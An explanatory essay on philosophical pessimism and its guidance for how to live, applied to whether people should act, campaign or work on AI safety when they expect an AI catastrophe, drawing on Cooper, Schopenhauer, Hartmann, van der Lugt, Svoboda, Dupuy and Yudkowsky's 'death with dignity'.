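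In the first two conditions, an ordinary comparison of costs and benefits may support preventing the worst outcome, so maximin adds little. If Ruth and Omar trust their 20%, they are in the first condition. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that nobody can justify a probability, governments are in the fourth. Ruth could then no longer cite her 20% as a reason for a halt, but she could cite maximin instead. Sunstein warns, though, that in the last two conditions, preventing the worst outcome may itself be extremely costly or may mean giving up a chance of enormous benefits.

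Omar can go further and argue that a halt could also end in extinction, through a pandemic or a nuclear war that AI would have prevented. The worst outcome is then the same for building AI and for halting, so maximin gives no reason to prefer either. The strong form of the precautionary principle forbids both, because nobody can show that either is safe. Sunstein made this general objection to the principle in *Laws of Fear* (2005).

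Ruth could answer that extinction is much less likely without AI than with it. If she is confident that the difference is large, she doesn't need precise figures to prefer a halt. But she is then comparing probabilities, which maximin was supposed to make unnecessary.

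## What have philosophical pessimists concluded about how to live?

Ruth and Omar disagree about what companies and governments should do, but each also has to decide how to live with a 20% chance of extinction. Philosophers have argued about a similar question for centuries. Philosophical pessimists think that human life is very bad and will probably stay that way, even without a catastrophe, but they have drawn very different conclusions from this view. Some recommend retreating to a garden, some recommend having no children, and one expected social progress to lead humanity to decide collectively to stop existing.

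### What makes someone a philosophical pessimist?

In *Being pluralistic about philosophical pessimism (Part 1)* (Open for Debate, 2025), Ian James Kidd, a philosopher at the University of Nottingham, bases pessimism on two judgements. The first is that the human condition is very bad, because some of its deep-rooted features work against the things that matter most to people. The second is that people have little or no prospect of making it substantially and permanently better. Most pessimists accept that limited, temporary improvements are possible, though the Romanian writer Emil Cioran thought the only clear one was in hygiene. Kidd doesn't require pessimists to expect things to get worse, because that claim is hard to justify and a condition that stays very bad is enough for pessimism.

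A pessimist in this sense doesn't need to have a high p(doom), and could think that AI is harmless but expect people to go on being miserable. Ruth could think that AI will probably kill everyone and still not be a pessimist, because she thinks life until then is wonderful.

A philosopher can also be a pessimist without being gloomy. *Buddhism as Pessimism* (Cooper, 2021) argues that Arthur Schopenhauer's philosophy would be just as pessimistic if he had been "as happy as a lark". The Buddha compared human life to a fire, a flood, and a chained dog that can only run around its post. But he and his disciples were energetic, and the early Buddhist texts condemn laziness as an obstacle to enlightenment.

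In Open for Debate's *Being pluralistic about philosophical pessimism (Part 2)* (2025), Kidd says a full doctrine of pessimism also needs content, context and guidance. The content is an account of what makes life bad. Common answers are that everyone ages and dies, that human striving has no meaning, that life is full of miseries such as failed projects and unrequited love, and that people are greedy, cruel and arrogant. Kidd uses "misanthropy" to mean morally condemning humanity for such vices, which needn't involve hating anyone. The context explains why life is like this. Some pessimists blame a particular culture, for instance one that has lost its belief in God, while others blame something permanent, such as human nature. The guidance is advice on how to live.

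The guidance doesn't follow from the two judgements, because one is an evaluation, the other is a forecast, and neither contains a recommendation. Suppose Ruth and Omar both become pessimists. Ruth gives up campaigning and moves to a cottage by the sea, because she thinks that large projects fail and that she can at least become calmer and kinder. Omar trains as a nurse, because if suffering is permanent, people will always need relief from it. They agree about the human condition and neither has made a mistake in logic, but they disagree about what one person can achieve and what is worth achieving.

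Philosophical misanthropes, who condemn humanity's moral character, have taken similarly varied stances. In *Varieties of Philosophical Misanthropy*, Kidd identifies four main ones. Immanuel Kant had already named two, the Enemy of humanity and the Fugitive from it, and Kidd adds the Activist and the Quietist.

In *What Pessimism Is*, Prescott (2012) defines pessimism as a stance that combines the belief that the bad prevails over the good with certain attitudes, commitments and intentions. This makes a pessimist's plans part of their pessimism rather than separate from it. Ruth and Omar would still agree about the human condition and live differently, but they would count as two kinds of pessimist.

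### Cooper's four responses

David Cooper, the philosopher who defended the Buddha's pessimism, published *Pessimism, Quietism and Nature as Refuge* in 2024. He starts from the pessimistic and misanthropic view that the human condition is very bad and that human vices are largely responsible. According to Kidd's (2024) review of the book, *David E. Cooper Pessimism, Quietism and Nature as Refuge*, Cooper considers four responses to this verdict. Each depends on something that Kidd's two judgements leave open.

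| Response | What the person does | What they have to add |
|---|---|---|
| Amnesia | Puts the verdict out of mind and carries on as before | Living in ignorance of the verdict doesn't make a life worse |
| Activism | Joins ambitious, collective efforts to improve the human condition | The efforts achieve enough to justify their costs, or are worth making even if they fail |
| Nihilism | Refuses to have children, or seeks human extinction | A world without people would be better, and the means of reaching it are permissible |
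| Quietism | Seeks virtue and tranquillity and does good on a small scale | These are the most important parts of a good life, and one person can partly achieve them |

Cooper rejects the first three. He thinks a good life requires freedom from illusion and self-deception, a view that Public Seminar (2024) reports he finds in Christian, Daoist, Buddhist, Stoic and Epicurean thought. This rules out amnesia, because the amnesiac is hiding from the truth. But someone who wrongly believes their life is going well still gets real enjoyment from the belief, so a pessimist who cared only about feeling good might do best to forget about pessimism. To reject amnesia, Cooper has to value the truth for some reason other than the pleasure it brings.

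Cooper uses "nihilism" to cover both a voluntary end to having children and the wish for human extinction by other means. According to Open for Debate, he objects that nihilistic policies often involve violence, sometimes out of hatred, and that it is hard to recruit people to the cause. He also argues that many nihilists are fantasising or pretending, since few people have the power to bring extinction about.

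The objection to violence relies on a moral claim about permissible means, and it doesn't apply to a couple who decide not to have children. The objection about power depends on the state of technology, so it would no longer apply to someone with a weapon that could kill everyone. A couple persuaded by Benatar's asymmetry could accept that humanity will continue without their help, because they only want to spare their own child.

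### Should a pessimist give up on activism?

Kidd expects more readers to resist Cooper's rejection of activism, by which he means ambitious, collective efforts to improve the human condition. Activists often blame suffering on particular social arrangements and hope to end it by changing them. Cooper thinks the arrangements are bad because people are selfish, greedy and obsessed with status. Public Seminar quotes his conclusion that such a society "does not have the moral resources to reform itself". In his view, a plan for everyone to consume much less doesn't help someone wondering how to live, because they know it won't happen, so they should ask how they can change themselves.

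Cooper also thinks that activism can make people worse. According to Kidd, Cooper argues that it gives "scope and encouragement" to anger, hubris and self-righteousness, and that ambitious attempts to improve the world do much harm. He would rather people looked after their own character first.

Part of Cooper's case against activism follows from pessimism itself. Pessimists judge that the human condition is likely to stay bad, so they can't expect activists to transform it. But many activists want something much smaller, such as a ban on a pesticide or the release of a prisoner, and pessimists can accept that such campaigns sometimes succeed. To reject these campaigns too, Cooper has to add that they do more harm than good, or that they harm participants more than they help anyone else.

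The best reply is that people can remove particular evils without curing human nature. Public Seminar's reviewer asks whether war, oppression and climate change won't simply continue if no activists are left to challenge them. People with the usual human vices abolished slavery in one country after another. Others have found new ways to exploit each other, but that doesn't make the abolitionists' work worthless to the people they freed. Even Schopenhauer, one of the bleakest pessimists, commended the abolition of slavery and praised British measures against cruelty to animals, as Hassan notes in *The Varieties of Pessimism*.

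Cooper's argument also counts against quietism. If human failings are too deep-rooted for a movement to overcome, an individual may not overcome them alone either. Kidd accepts that all but a few quietists fall short of their aims. Cooper can answer that partial success is worthwhile, but an activist can say the same about a reform that relieves only some suffering. Quietists may even depend on activists. Cooper thinks that forests and other natural places are the best refuges from human society, and some of them will survive only if people campaign to protect them.

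Cooper's warnings are more convincing as advice about particular campaigns. An angry movement with no chance of success may harm its members and help nobody, but a vaccination programme can save thousands of children without improving anyone's character. Cooper needs evidence about what each kind of effort achieves, and a general verdict on humanity can't provide it.

Cooper's argument depends on misanthropy as well as pessimism, and people can hold one without the other. In Daily Philosophy's *The Rhetoric of Refuge*, he describes a pessimist who blames the gods or bad luck for the human condition and thinks that people are innocent. That pessimist has less reason to fear that activism will bring out the worst in people. Norlock (2021), in *Misanthropy and Misanthropes*, shares Cooper's harsh verdict on humanity, but thinks that people can have misanthropic thoughts without letting them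 govern the rest of their moral outlook. She suggests that pessimism without misanthropy may be more ethically appropriate for some people.

Other pessimists defend activism without expecting it to work. New Humanist's *Why pessimists are best at finding hope in the darkness* describes the philosopher Mara van der Lugt's view that effort towards a worthy goal is worthwhile whatever the outcome. If she is right, Cooper can't dismiss a campaign just by showing that it will probably fail.

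### What does a quietist do all day?

Quietists still do what little good they can, without expecting it to transform the world. A quietist might join a religious community or visit one for a retreat, become absorbed in music, or learn to live with what they can't change. Cooper calls his own version "humane wu-wei", after the Daoist ideal of "non-action", which combines spontaneity with a distrust of ambitious attempts to alter the world.

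Kidd's examples include Epicurus, the Daoist sage Zhuangzi and the writer Paul Kingsnorth. According to the Los Angeles Review of Books' *A Mutable Cloud*, Kingsnorth joined protests against road-building in Britain in the mid-1990s and spent nearly two decades in environmental and anti-globalisation activism and journalism. By 2008 he no longer believed that environmental activism would change the world. He withdrew from it and wrote essays defending nature for its own sake.

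Cooper thinks quietists need places of refuge, where they can get away from the cruelty and vanity of ordinary social life. In Daily Philosophy, he admits that a refuge can fail. Family and work may intrude, or the person may bring their ambitions with them or become too fond of the place. The Japanese monk Kamo no Chōmei, who lived alone in a hut ten feet square, wrote in 1212 that his love of the hut was itself an attachment, which was what he had hoped to escape. A refuge may also stop giving relief for no obvious reason. The nature writer Richard Mabey lost his pleasure in the natural world during a long depression, and even the return of the house martins in spring left him unmoved.

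Even a successful quietist never completely loses the disquiet that comes with pessimism. Cooper also thinks confidence in this way of living is unstable unless the person feels in harmony with something beyond the everyday world, which different traditions call God, spirit or the Way. A pessimist who believes in nothing like this would need another source of confidence.

Quietism also depends on a claim about what matters most. A doctor who leaves her hospital for a hut in the forest may become wiser and calmer while some of her patients go without treatment. Cooper denies that quietism is selfish, and a quietist doctor could stay at the hospital and give up hoping to reform the health service. But if she leaves, she has to believe that her own virtue and peace of mind matter more than the help she could have given, or that somebody else will give it. The badness of human life doesn't show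 that either belief is true.

### Schopenhauer's denial of the will

Nineteenth-century German pessimists started from a stronger claim than Kidd's. They thought that life isn't worth living and that it would be better if the world didn't exist. They usually argued that life contains more suffering than pleasure. Hassan points out that this supports their conclusion only if hedonism is true, meaning that only pleasure is good in itself and only suffering is bad in itself. Kant agreed that lasting happiness is impossible and that a life judged by enjoyment alone is worth less than nothing. But he didn't think enjoyment was the right measure, and few people call him a pessimist.

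Schopenhauer, who published *The World as Will and Representation* in 1818, thought that everything in the world is an expression of one blind, aimless striving, which he called the will. In people, it takes the form of endless wanting. Wanting something involves feeling the lack of it, which is painful, and any obstacle makes the pain worse. Those who get what they want soon want something else or become bored. Their pleasure is nearly always relief from the pain of wanting. If hunger lowers someone's well-being to −3, a meal can bring it back to 0 but no higher. A life of wanting and getting can therefore reach 0 at best, and most people have far more unsatisfied wants than satisfied ones. Schopenhauer allowed for a few positive pleasures, such as purely intellectual ones, but he thought they were too rare and brief to outweigh the suffering.

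Schopenhauer advised denying the will, as Christian saints and Indian ascetics do when they renounce their natural desires. He didn't think social reform could achieve the same result, because removing one kind of suffering makes room for another. People who escape poverty go on to suffer from envy, ambition or illness, and if they avoid all of these, from boredom.

He rejected suicide as well. He argued that a person who kills himself still wants to live and is only dissatisfied with the life he has. He also argued that the person's death does not affect the will, which carries on in everyone else.

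To get from his verdict to his advice, Schopenhauer has to assume that a person can stop wanting, which is surprising if wanting is the essence of everything that exists. His advice is also in tension with his ethics, in which compassion is the source of moral action. A compassionate person wants to relieve the suffering of others, while an ascetic tries to want nothing. In *Weltschmerz*, a review of Frederick Beiser's 2016 history of German pessimism, Shapshay complains that Beiser pays too little attention to this tension.

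### Hartmann and Mainländer on progress

Eduard von Hartmann, for a time a better-known pessimist than Schopenhauer, thought that some pleasures are more than relief from pain. In *Philosophy of the Unconscious* (1869), he included art, science and good food among them. But he thought that people feel pain more strongly than pleasure. He would rather hear nothing than hear five minutes of discords followed by five minutes of fine music. He agreed with the optimist Gottfried Leibniz that this is the best of all possible worlds, but thought it was still worse than no world at all.

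Hartmann agreed with Schopenhauer that the will should come to an end, but he thought one person's asceticism was useless because the will carries on everywhere else. Humanity would have to end it together, once people around the world understood that striving is futile and could communicate well enough to make a joint decision. This is the "universal suicide" of humankind that Open for Debate calls alarming. In the meantime, he thought people should take part in social and cultural progress because it brings that decision closer. Hartmann therefore also has to assume that history is moving toward such a decision and that a collective decision could succeed where an individual one fails.

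Hartmann didn't expect this progress to make people happier. According to Shapshay, he thought it was hopeless to try to improve the lot of the masses, but that an elite could justify its existence by contributing to a culture that only social inequality makes possible. Valverde reports in *Frederick C. Beiser*, another review of Beiser's book, that Hartmann saw war and colonialism as tools of progress. A person could accept everything Hartmann believed about suffering and still think it wrong to sacrifice living people for a distant goal.

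Other pessimists did want to relieve suffering. Valverde writes that many German optimists opposed welfare reforms because they were certain that progress would come anyway. Pessimists wanted the state to intervene, even though they thought the world was getting worse.

Philipp Mainländer sympathized with the poor and longed for non-existence. In *The Philosophy of Redemption* (1876), he argued that death redeems people from suffering and that nothing comes after it. Schopenhauer believed in a single will that survives every individual, but Mainländer thought that only individual wills exist, so each ends when the person dies. Mainländer killed himself soon after the book appeared. His theory doesn't show that anyone has a reason to die. A dead person feels no relief, and death also takes away whatever would have been good in the rest of their life. Mainländer could dismiss that loss only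 because he also claimed that no life is worth continuing.

Mainländer thought non-existence was better than life, but he also wanted democracy and social reform. He wanted them partly out of compassion, since people who are suffering now need help whatever the value of life as a whole. He also wanted them because he thought that even socialism wouldn't end suffering. Once people had all the comforts they had hoped for, they would discover that life still wasn't worth living and would be ready to give it up.

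If that prediction is wrong, the same reforms would count against Mainländer's pessimism. James Sully, a psychologist who criticised the pessimists, pointed out that even if life has so far contained more misery than happiness, people might be able to reverse the balance. He and Mainländer could therefore support the same reforms while expecting them to prove opposite things about pessimism.

### Can a person affirm a life full of suffering?

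Friedrich Nietzsche took Schopenhauer's account of suffering seriously but rejected hedonism. In *The Birth of Tragedy* (1872), he suggested that the world could be justified only as an aesthetic phenomenon, much as a tragedy can be magnificent although terrible things happen in it. He later wrote about affirming life, including its suffering. In *The Gay Science* (1882), he imagines a demon telling you that you will live your life again, exactly as it was, infinitely many times, and asks whether you would be horrified or think it the best news you had ever heard.

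Kant thought that nobody would start life again just for the enjoyment. Nietzsche could agree and still affirm life, because he came to think that a good life has dignity, which comes from striving for something of ultimate value. If a novelist spends five miserable years on a great book, a hedonist may conclude that she should have done something else. Nietzsche needn't, even if she never enjoys the result. His advice to affirm life therefore depends on a different view of what makes a life good. He also came to doubt that anyone can judge the value of life as a whole, so he doesn't fully share the other pessimists' verdict.

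Nietzsche's answer works best for people whose suffering is part of something they care about. Schopenhauer retold a traveller's account of a field in Java covered with the skeletons of giant tortoises. When the tortoises came ashore to lay eggs, wild dogs turned them on their backs and ate them alive. A tortoise has no ideals that could make its pain worthwhile, and neither does a baby with a fatal disease. Someone who wants to affirm a world that contains such lives needs a reason besides the value of their own striving.

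The political theorist Joshua Foa Dienstag thinks the pessimists mainly oppose the belief in progress. In *Pessimism* (2006), he reads them as teaching a way of living without expecting history to make things better. People who expect progress may treat the present as a mere step towards the future, and feel cheated when the future disappoints them. Those who give up that expectation can pay more attention to what they are doing now and be more open to whatever happens. Dienstag therefore thinks pessimism can be liberating, and he doesn't take it to recommend resignation.

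His advice relies on the claims that expecting progress harms people and that an action can be worthwhile without contributing to progress. But people can follow it in opposite ways. One campaigner may work harder once she no longer needs to believe that her side will win. Another may realise that she only went to meetings because she expected to win, and stop going.

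## Is there reason to act when failure is expected?

A campaigner who quits because she no longer expects to win may still think human life is wonderful. She is making a forecast about one campaign, whereas the philosophical pessimists judged life in general. In *Don't despair about being a pessimist*, Kidd points out that people can be pessimistic about anything from this afternoon's meeting to the survival of humankind, and that they can do something about only some of these things.

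### A bleak forecast and a cheerful view of life

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) forecast that if anyone builds superintelligence, everyone will die. In *Are you just pessimistic?*, they deny that this forecast comes from general pessimism. They are keener than most people on nuclear power, genetic engineering and nanotechnology, and they think they worry less than most about nuclear war and the worst climate scenarios. They believe in the goodness of humanity and think the future will probably be wonderful if we avoid wiping ourselves out.

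A philosophical pessimist can hold the opposite combination of views. In *Pessimism*, Van Der Lugt traces the word to an 18th-century debate about whether the good things in life outweigh the bad. The philosopher Pierre Bayle thought that one hour of real suffering could outweigh five or six comfortable days. Someone who agreed with Bayle could still expect humanity to last for a million years, but would see less to gain from that future than Yudkowsky and Soares do.

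Yudkowsky and Soares also think catastrophe is avoidable. They believe humanity can stop developing superintelligence, and that even someone who puts the risk at "maybe fifty-fifty" has more than enough reason to support an aggressive international response.

### Does a high risk make effort pointless?

Van der Lugt quotes Noam Chomsky's view that we can either be pessimistic and give up, or be optimistic and perhaps make the world better. This view assumes that people who expect to fail have no reason to try.

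Suppose Ruth now thinks humanity has a 5% chance of surviving AI, while Omar puts it at 90%. Both think a treaty would add five percentage points, raising Ruth's figure to 10% and Omar's to 95%. With eight billion people alive, the treaty would prevent 400 million expected deaths on either estimate. If survival would be equally valuable in both cases, Ruth has as much reason as Omar to want the treaty, even though she expects everyone to die with or without it.

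Ruth might still have less reason to campaign for it. If her estimate is so low because she thinks the major powers will never cooperate, she should also doubt that they will sign. A high risk is often a sign that a problem is hard to solve. But then her reason to give up would be that the campaign would achieve so little, and that reason could also apply to a small risk that nobody knows how to reduce. A small risk also leaves less room for improvement, since someone who puts it at 2% can't expect any campaign to cut it by more than two percentage points.

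People have a reason to give up when they think nothing they do will change the outcome. Van der Lugt points out that optimists can believe this too. Someone who is sure that progress will solve climate change has as little reason to work on it as someone who is sure that nothing will. According to *In Defence of Despair about Climate Breakdown*, the philosopher Catriona McKinnon argues that despair suits only situations we can't affect, so it is the wrong response to climate change, which we can affect. One person's actions usually make only a tiny difference, whether the risk is high or low.

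### Improving a future that will still be bad

The philosopher Toby Svoboda, in *A Philosophical Case for Ecological Pessimism*, expects an ecological catastrophe but thinks we should try to improve things anyway. He argues that catastrophe is likely unless people respond quickly and seriously to dangers such as climate change and mass extinction, and that they probably won't. His pessimism is a belief about the future, so a person can hold it without feeling afraid or sad. He doesn't claim to know which catastrophe will happen. Ten independent dangers, each with a 7% chance of causing a catastrophe, would together create about a 52% chance of at least one.

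Svoboda gives two reasons to act. First, some catastrophes are worse than others, so even if limiting global warming to 2°C is a lost cause, people should still try to prevent 5°C. Second, there is good reason to adopt a policy that would cut the probability of a catastrophe from 0.9 to 0.6, even though the catastrophe would still be more likely than not. He compares this to seeing two people drowning when you can save only one, where being unable to save the other is no excuse for doing nothing.

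Svoboda calls this approach meliorism, a term he takes from American pragmatists such as Charles Peirce and William James. Meliorists believe that people can improve the world but not perfect it. Svoboda therefore asks what is feasible, meaning what people could realistically do in present conditions. Ending all greenhouse gas emissions within three months isn't feasible. Governments could use taxes to encourage renewable energy, but he thinks this would fall far short of what is needed. He is pessimistic because he believes that feasible measures won't prevent a catastrophe.

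This leads him to consider policies he would reject in a better world, such as spraying particles into the upper atmosphere to reflect sunlight and cool the planet. Spraying could disrupt rainfall in some regions, and stopping suddenly could cause rapid warming. In a just world, countries would have cut their emissions decades ago and would not need to take these risks. But if they keep failing to cut emissions, he thinks spraying might do less harm than the alternatives. For the same reason, someone who believes that only a worldwide halt would make AI safe, but that governments will never agree to one, could support safeguards she considers inadequate.

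Svoboda's point about two and five degrees of warming applies less easily to AI, because extinction, unlike warming, has no milder form. A milder AI catastrophe is possible, for instance if people lose control of the world but survive, and some work might make that outcome more likely than extinction. Even if extinction is certain, delaying it has some value, because people who would have died in 2035 could live until 2045. The argument for cutting a risk from 0.9 to 0.6 applies to AI unchanged, because it works for any catastrophe.

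### Acting without expecting to win

Both of Svoboda's reasons depend on making things better than they would otherwise be. Van der Lugt, in *Hopeful Pessimism*, looks for reasons that depend less on results. She wants people to strive for change without expecting anything except the knowledge that they have done what they morally ought to do.

She calls the expectation of a good outcome "green hope". "Blue hope" means carrying on, out of love and determination, even when failure is likely. Inside Story explains that she took the colours from two versions of *Hope*, a 19th-century painting by G. F. Watts. It compares her distinction to one made by Václav Havel, the Czech dissident who later became president. Havel contrasted hope for a result with the certainty that something makes sense however it turns out.

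Van der Lugt finds a similar attitude in the French writer Albert Camus. According to *Forget hope. Be a hopeful pessimist instead* (The Irish Times, 2025), Camus distrusted hope in any "great idea", religious or secular, that distracted people from reality. Van der Lugt thinks he acted because we owe it to others to prevent their suffering as best we can. She also discusses the Jewish fighters who rose against the Nazis in the Warsaw ghetto in 1943 with almost no chance of winning. New Humanist quotes her view that justice, dignity and solidarity justified the revolt.

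*Hope Without God?*, a review of the book in First Things, objects that if it really is too late to limit climate change, hope is irrational and activism is futile. The reviewer agrees that it can be noble to carry on when defeat is certain, but thinks this makes sense only if there is a God. Without God, the reviewer argues, an activist can give her own life a meaning but can't claim that anyone ought to act. Many philosophers believe in moral duties but not in God, and they wouldn't accept this.

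The comparison with the Titanic is fair only if nothing the activist does can help anyone. Filling one more lifeboat would have saved the people in it, even though the ship would still have sunk. Van der Lugt describes our duty as preventing what suffering we can, so a campaign can be worthwhile without achieving its main goal.

Someone who acts from duty still needs some forecasts. Suppose a researcher knows that her experiments can't make AI any safer, but continues because it is noble to try, when she could be looking after her sick father. If her duty is to prevent what suffering she can, she should go to him. The Warsaw fighters had a further reason to resist, since surrendering to people who meant to murder them would have been a humiliation. It is harder to see what dignity the researcher would lose by giving up useless experiments.

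### Warnings that people make in order to be wrong

A person may also predict a disaster in the hope of preventing it. In *Enlightened Doomsaying and the Concern for the Future*, Dupuy retells a parable by the German philosopher Günther Anders. Noah is tired of warning people about a flood that never comes. He dresses in sackcloth and ashes, which only someone mourning a close relative may wear, and goes into the city. A crowd asks him who has died. He answers that many people have, and that the dead are the people in the crowd. When they ask when this happened, he says, "Tomorrow." He is mourning them today because after the flood nobody will be left to mourn them. That evening a carpenter comes to help him build an ark, so that the prediction "may become false".

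Dupuy, a French philosopher, thinks that people often know about a danger without really believing in it. Noah's warning succeeds because he makes the flood seem as real as something that has already happened. But successful prophets can expect little thanks, because the disaster they warned of doesn't come. The philosopher Hans Jonas thought it would be the height of injustice to mock people who raised an alarm if the disaster didn't come, since their warning may have prevented it. In *Les paradoxes de la prophétie de malheur*, Dupuy (2020) notes that the French "collapsologists", who predict the collapse of industrial civilisation, accept Jonas's point. Dupuy himself considers the role of prophet of doom essential in the world today.

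If the warning prevents the disaster, though, the prediction may never have been true. The usual answer is that Noah was only describing what would happen if nobody built an ark. Dupuy compares this kind of warning to a traffic report that persuades drivers to avoid a busy road. Such a warning isn't strictly a prediction, because it describes a future the speaker hopes to prevent.

Dupuy doubts that people will act on a disaster they regard as merely possible. He wants them to imagine looking back on it from a later date, when it will seem to have been inevitable, while remembering that it is an accident that might not happen. He admits this is paradoxical. The exercise also risks defeating its purpose, because someone completely convinced that the flood was inevitable would have no reason to prevent it; the carpenter helps only because he thinks he can make the prediction false.

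The same problem affects anyone who publishes a p(doom). Suppose the risk of an AI catastrophe is 60% if governments do nothing and 5% if they act, and that the chance of their acting equals whatever risk a trusted forecaster announces. If she announces 60%, there is a 60% chance that they act, so the real risk falls to 27% and her forecast is wrong. If she then announces 27%, governments are less likely to act and the risk rises to 45%. Her forecast is accurate only if she announces about 39%. If she announces that catastrophe is certain and people believe her, governments will definitely act and the risk will be only 5%, so her least accurate forecast would save the most lives.

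She can be both honest and useful by announcing the two conditional figures, 60% if governments do nothing and 5% if they act. These remain correct whatever governments do. Climate forecasts also need to be conditional on what people do. Dupuy notes that scientists expected between two and six degrees of warming by 2100, and that half of this uncertainty came from not knowing how far people would cut their emissions.

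Even a conditional warning can be hard to check afterwards, because a disaster that people prevented can look just like one that was never going to happen. Scientists can check some cases, such as the Montreal Protocol, which Svoboda mentions. They understand how the chemicals restricted by the treaty destroy ozone, so they can estimate what would have happened without it. If governments halted AI and nobody died, there might be no comparable way to tell whether the halt had saved humanity or merely delayed useful technology.

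### Death with dignity

In 2022 Yudkowsky announced a new strategy of "death with dignity". The title was an April Fools' joke, but he meant most of the argument seriously. Ladish, in *Don’t die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, divides it into three claims:

1. Humanity is very probably doomed, because it is extremely hard to give AI the right goals and nobody has a plausible plan for doing so.
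2. The right response is to maximise the log odds of humanity's survival.
3. People can do this best by aiming to die with dignity.

The odds of survival are the probability of surviving divided by the probability of not surviving. A 1% chance means odds of 1 to 99. Yudkowsky measures dignity on a logarithmic scale, so each doubling of the odds earns one unit, or bit, of dignity. Doubling odds of 1 to 99 gives 2 to 99, a chance of about 2%.

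| Change in the chance of survival | Gain in percentage points | Gain in bits of dignity |
|---|---|---|
| 1% to 2% | 1 | 1.0 |
| 5% to 10% | 5 | 1.1 |
| 50% to 55% | 5 | 0.3 |
| 50% to 67% | 17 | 1.0 |
| 90% to 95% | 5 | 1.1 |

This scale gives people who expect to fail something they can achieve. Raising the chance of survival from 0.001% to 0.002% feels like accomplishing nothing, but it counts as a whole bit. However, the scale is a misleading measure of how much good someone has done. A bit adds about 17 percentage points to the chance of survival if that chance starts at 50%, but only a thousandth of a point if it starts at 0.001%. Yudkowsky himself worked hardest when he thought the chance was around 50%, because effort mattered most then. By 2022 he was taking more time off.

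The scale can also mislead people who are choosing between projects. Suppose the chance of survival is 1%. One project would certainly raise it to 2%. Another has a 10% chance of raising it to 20% and otherwise does nothing, which makes the overall chance 2.9%. The second project is better for humanity, yet it raises survival by only about half a bit on average, compared with one bit for the first. People can avoid this mistake by working out the overall chance of survival for each project before converting it to bits.

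Yudkowsky doesn't think dignity means accepting death quietly, since that wouldn't improve the odds of survival. He also rejects two responses to a bleak forecast. One is to act as if an unlikely plan will work because everyone is doomed if it doesn't. People who do this tend to keep adding convenient assumptions, and three independent assumptions that are each 20% likely have only a 0.8% chance of all being true. The other is to lie to keep people calm. He thinks that if good people lied, nobody could rely on their word, and they would find it harder to work together.

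### Does talk of doom make people give up?

Ladish accepts Yudkowsky's first two claims for the sake of argument and disputes only the third. He finds "dying with dignity" demotivating and depressing, and doesn't think it would help him improve the odds. Some readers found the post very upsetting, and one said it brought them to tears. Others seemed to cope well.

Ladish prefers the advice to "play to your outs". In card games, an out is a card that would turn a losing hand into a winning one. If only an ace can save you, you should play as if the next card will be an ace, because you will lose with any other card anyway. This reasoning is sound when you know which cards would save you and playing for them has no downside, even though it sounds like the reasoning Yudkowsky warns against. With AI, nobody has a complete list of the outs, and a bad plan could use up money and people that a better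 plan needed. Ladish and Yudkowsky both want to maximise the chance of survival, but they could also agree on p(doom) and still disagree about which attitude makes people more effective.

If ecological pessimism became widespread, its effect on people's motivation to act together would depend on human psychology, and Svoboda says he doesn't know what that effect would be. He separates this from whether people have a reason to act, since someone can have an excellent reason to get out of bed and still not do it. Van der Lugt expects pessimism to help, because she thinks activists who depend on success burn out quickly, while those who expect setbacks can keep going.

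Van der Lugt and Ladish could both be right, because a message that discourages people today might still prepare them for years of disappointment. Researchers could test Ladish's worry by randomly assigning people to read a hopeless or a hopeful account of the same danger, then counting how many volunteer to help. Testing van der Lugt's claim would require following activists for years. Even if the pessimists stayed longer, pessimism might not be the cause, since unusually determined people may be better able to face a bleak forecast.

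Bleak forecasts may still be true even if they discourage people. Svoboda recalls a story by the philosopher William Clifford about a shipowner who sincerely believed his ship was safe because he had never inspected it properly. The ship sank and the sailors died. Motivation is also only part of what makes people effective. If a frank warning made a fifth of AI safety researchers quit but led the rest to choose projects that were 50% more useful, their total contribution would rise by 20%.

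## Should an individual leave, join or oppose the companies building AI?

A researcher who decides to keep trying still has to choose where to work, and her view of what governments should do doesn't settle that choice. At the end of October 2025, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith left Open Philanthropy, an organisation that funds AI safety research, for a job at Anthropic. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025), he puts the probability that technology like Anthropic's destroys humanity's entire future at 10% or more. He thinks that nobody has an adequate plan for building superintelligence safely, that the medical and economic benefits don't currently justify the risk, and that a wiser world wouldn't let any company try. He joined anyway, to help decide what character and values Anthropic's AI system, Claude, should have.

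Even if no company should be allowed to do what Anthropic is doing, it doesn't follow that nobody should work for one, so Carlsmith's essay isn't a complete case against working at Anthropic, although one commenter read it that way. A government that imposes a halt changes what every company does, but if Carlsmith alone stays away, the companies carry on. He doesn't even think that Anthropic should shut down on its own at present, though he thinks a time may come when it should drop out of the race.

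### How likely is one person to make the difference?

In a Pascal's mugging, somebody demands a sacrifice in return for a tiny chance of a vast gain. The name comes from Blaise Pascal's argument that people should bet on God because the possible reward is infinite. Some people dismiss AI safety work as a Pascal's mugging, and others answer that a 20% chance of catastrophe isn't tiny.

A story from 2026 shows what is wrong with that answer. At the end of time, God will toss a coin and send everyone to heaven if it lands heads and to hell if tails. A stranger in an alley offers to make it land heads if you give him your wallet. When you object that this is a mugging, he points out that the chance of hell is 50%. You should still keep your wallet, because he almost certainly can't influence the coin.

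Before Ruth gives up teaching to work on AI safety, she needs to know how likely her work is to prevent a catastrophe. The figures here are invented for illustration. Suppose 10,000 people work on AI safety and together cut the risk from 22% to 20%. On average, each of them has a one in 500,000 chance of preventing the catastrophe. Ruth's chance would probably be lower, since others have already taken the most useful jobs, so suppose it is one in a million. She might also make things worse, for example by helping to develop a technique that companies use to build more powerful AI. If the chance of that causing a catastrophe is one in two million, her net chance of preventing one is also one in two million. If a catastrophe would kill all eight billion people alive, her work would save 4,000 lives on average.

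If she would otherwise save 80 lives by giving part of her teacher's salary to a malaria charity, working on AI safety looks far better. The two options are equal when her net chance of preventing a catastrophe is one in 100 million. None of this would change if the total risk were 60% and her work had the same effect on it. But if the chances of helping and harming were reversed, her new career would cause 4,000 deaths on average, and a higher total risk wouldn't make it better.

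Some people argue that individuals can help because almost anyone is at most about four introductions away from a president or the head of an AI company. That argument is weaker than it seems, because hundreds of millions of other people are just as close. Voting is a better comparison. The statistician Andrew Gelman and colleagues estimated that the average American voter had about a one in 60 million chance of deciding the 2008 presidential election, and few people call voting a Pascal's mugging. But voting takes an hour, while Ruth would be giving up her career. Cancer researchers also face long odds, but their field makes progress every year, so they can see which kinds of work help. AI safety researchers have much less evidence of what helps.

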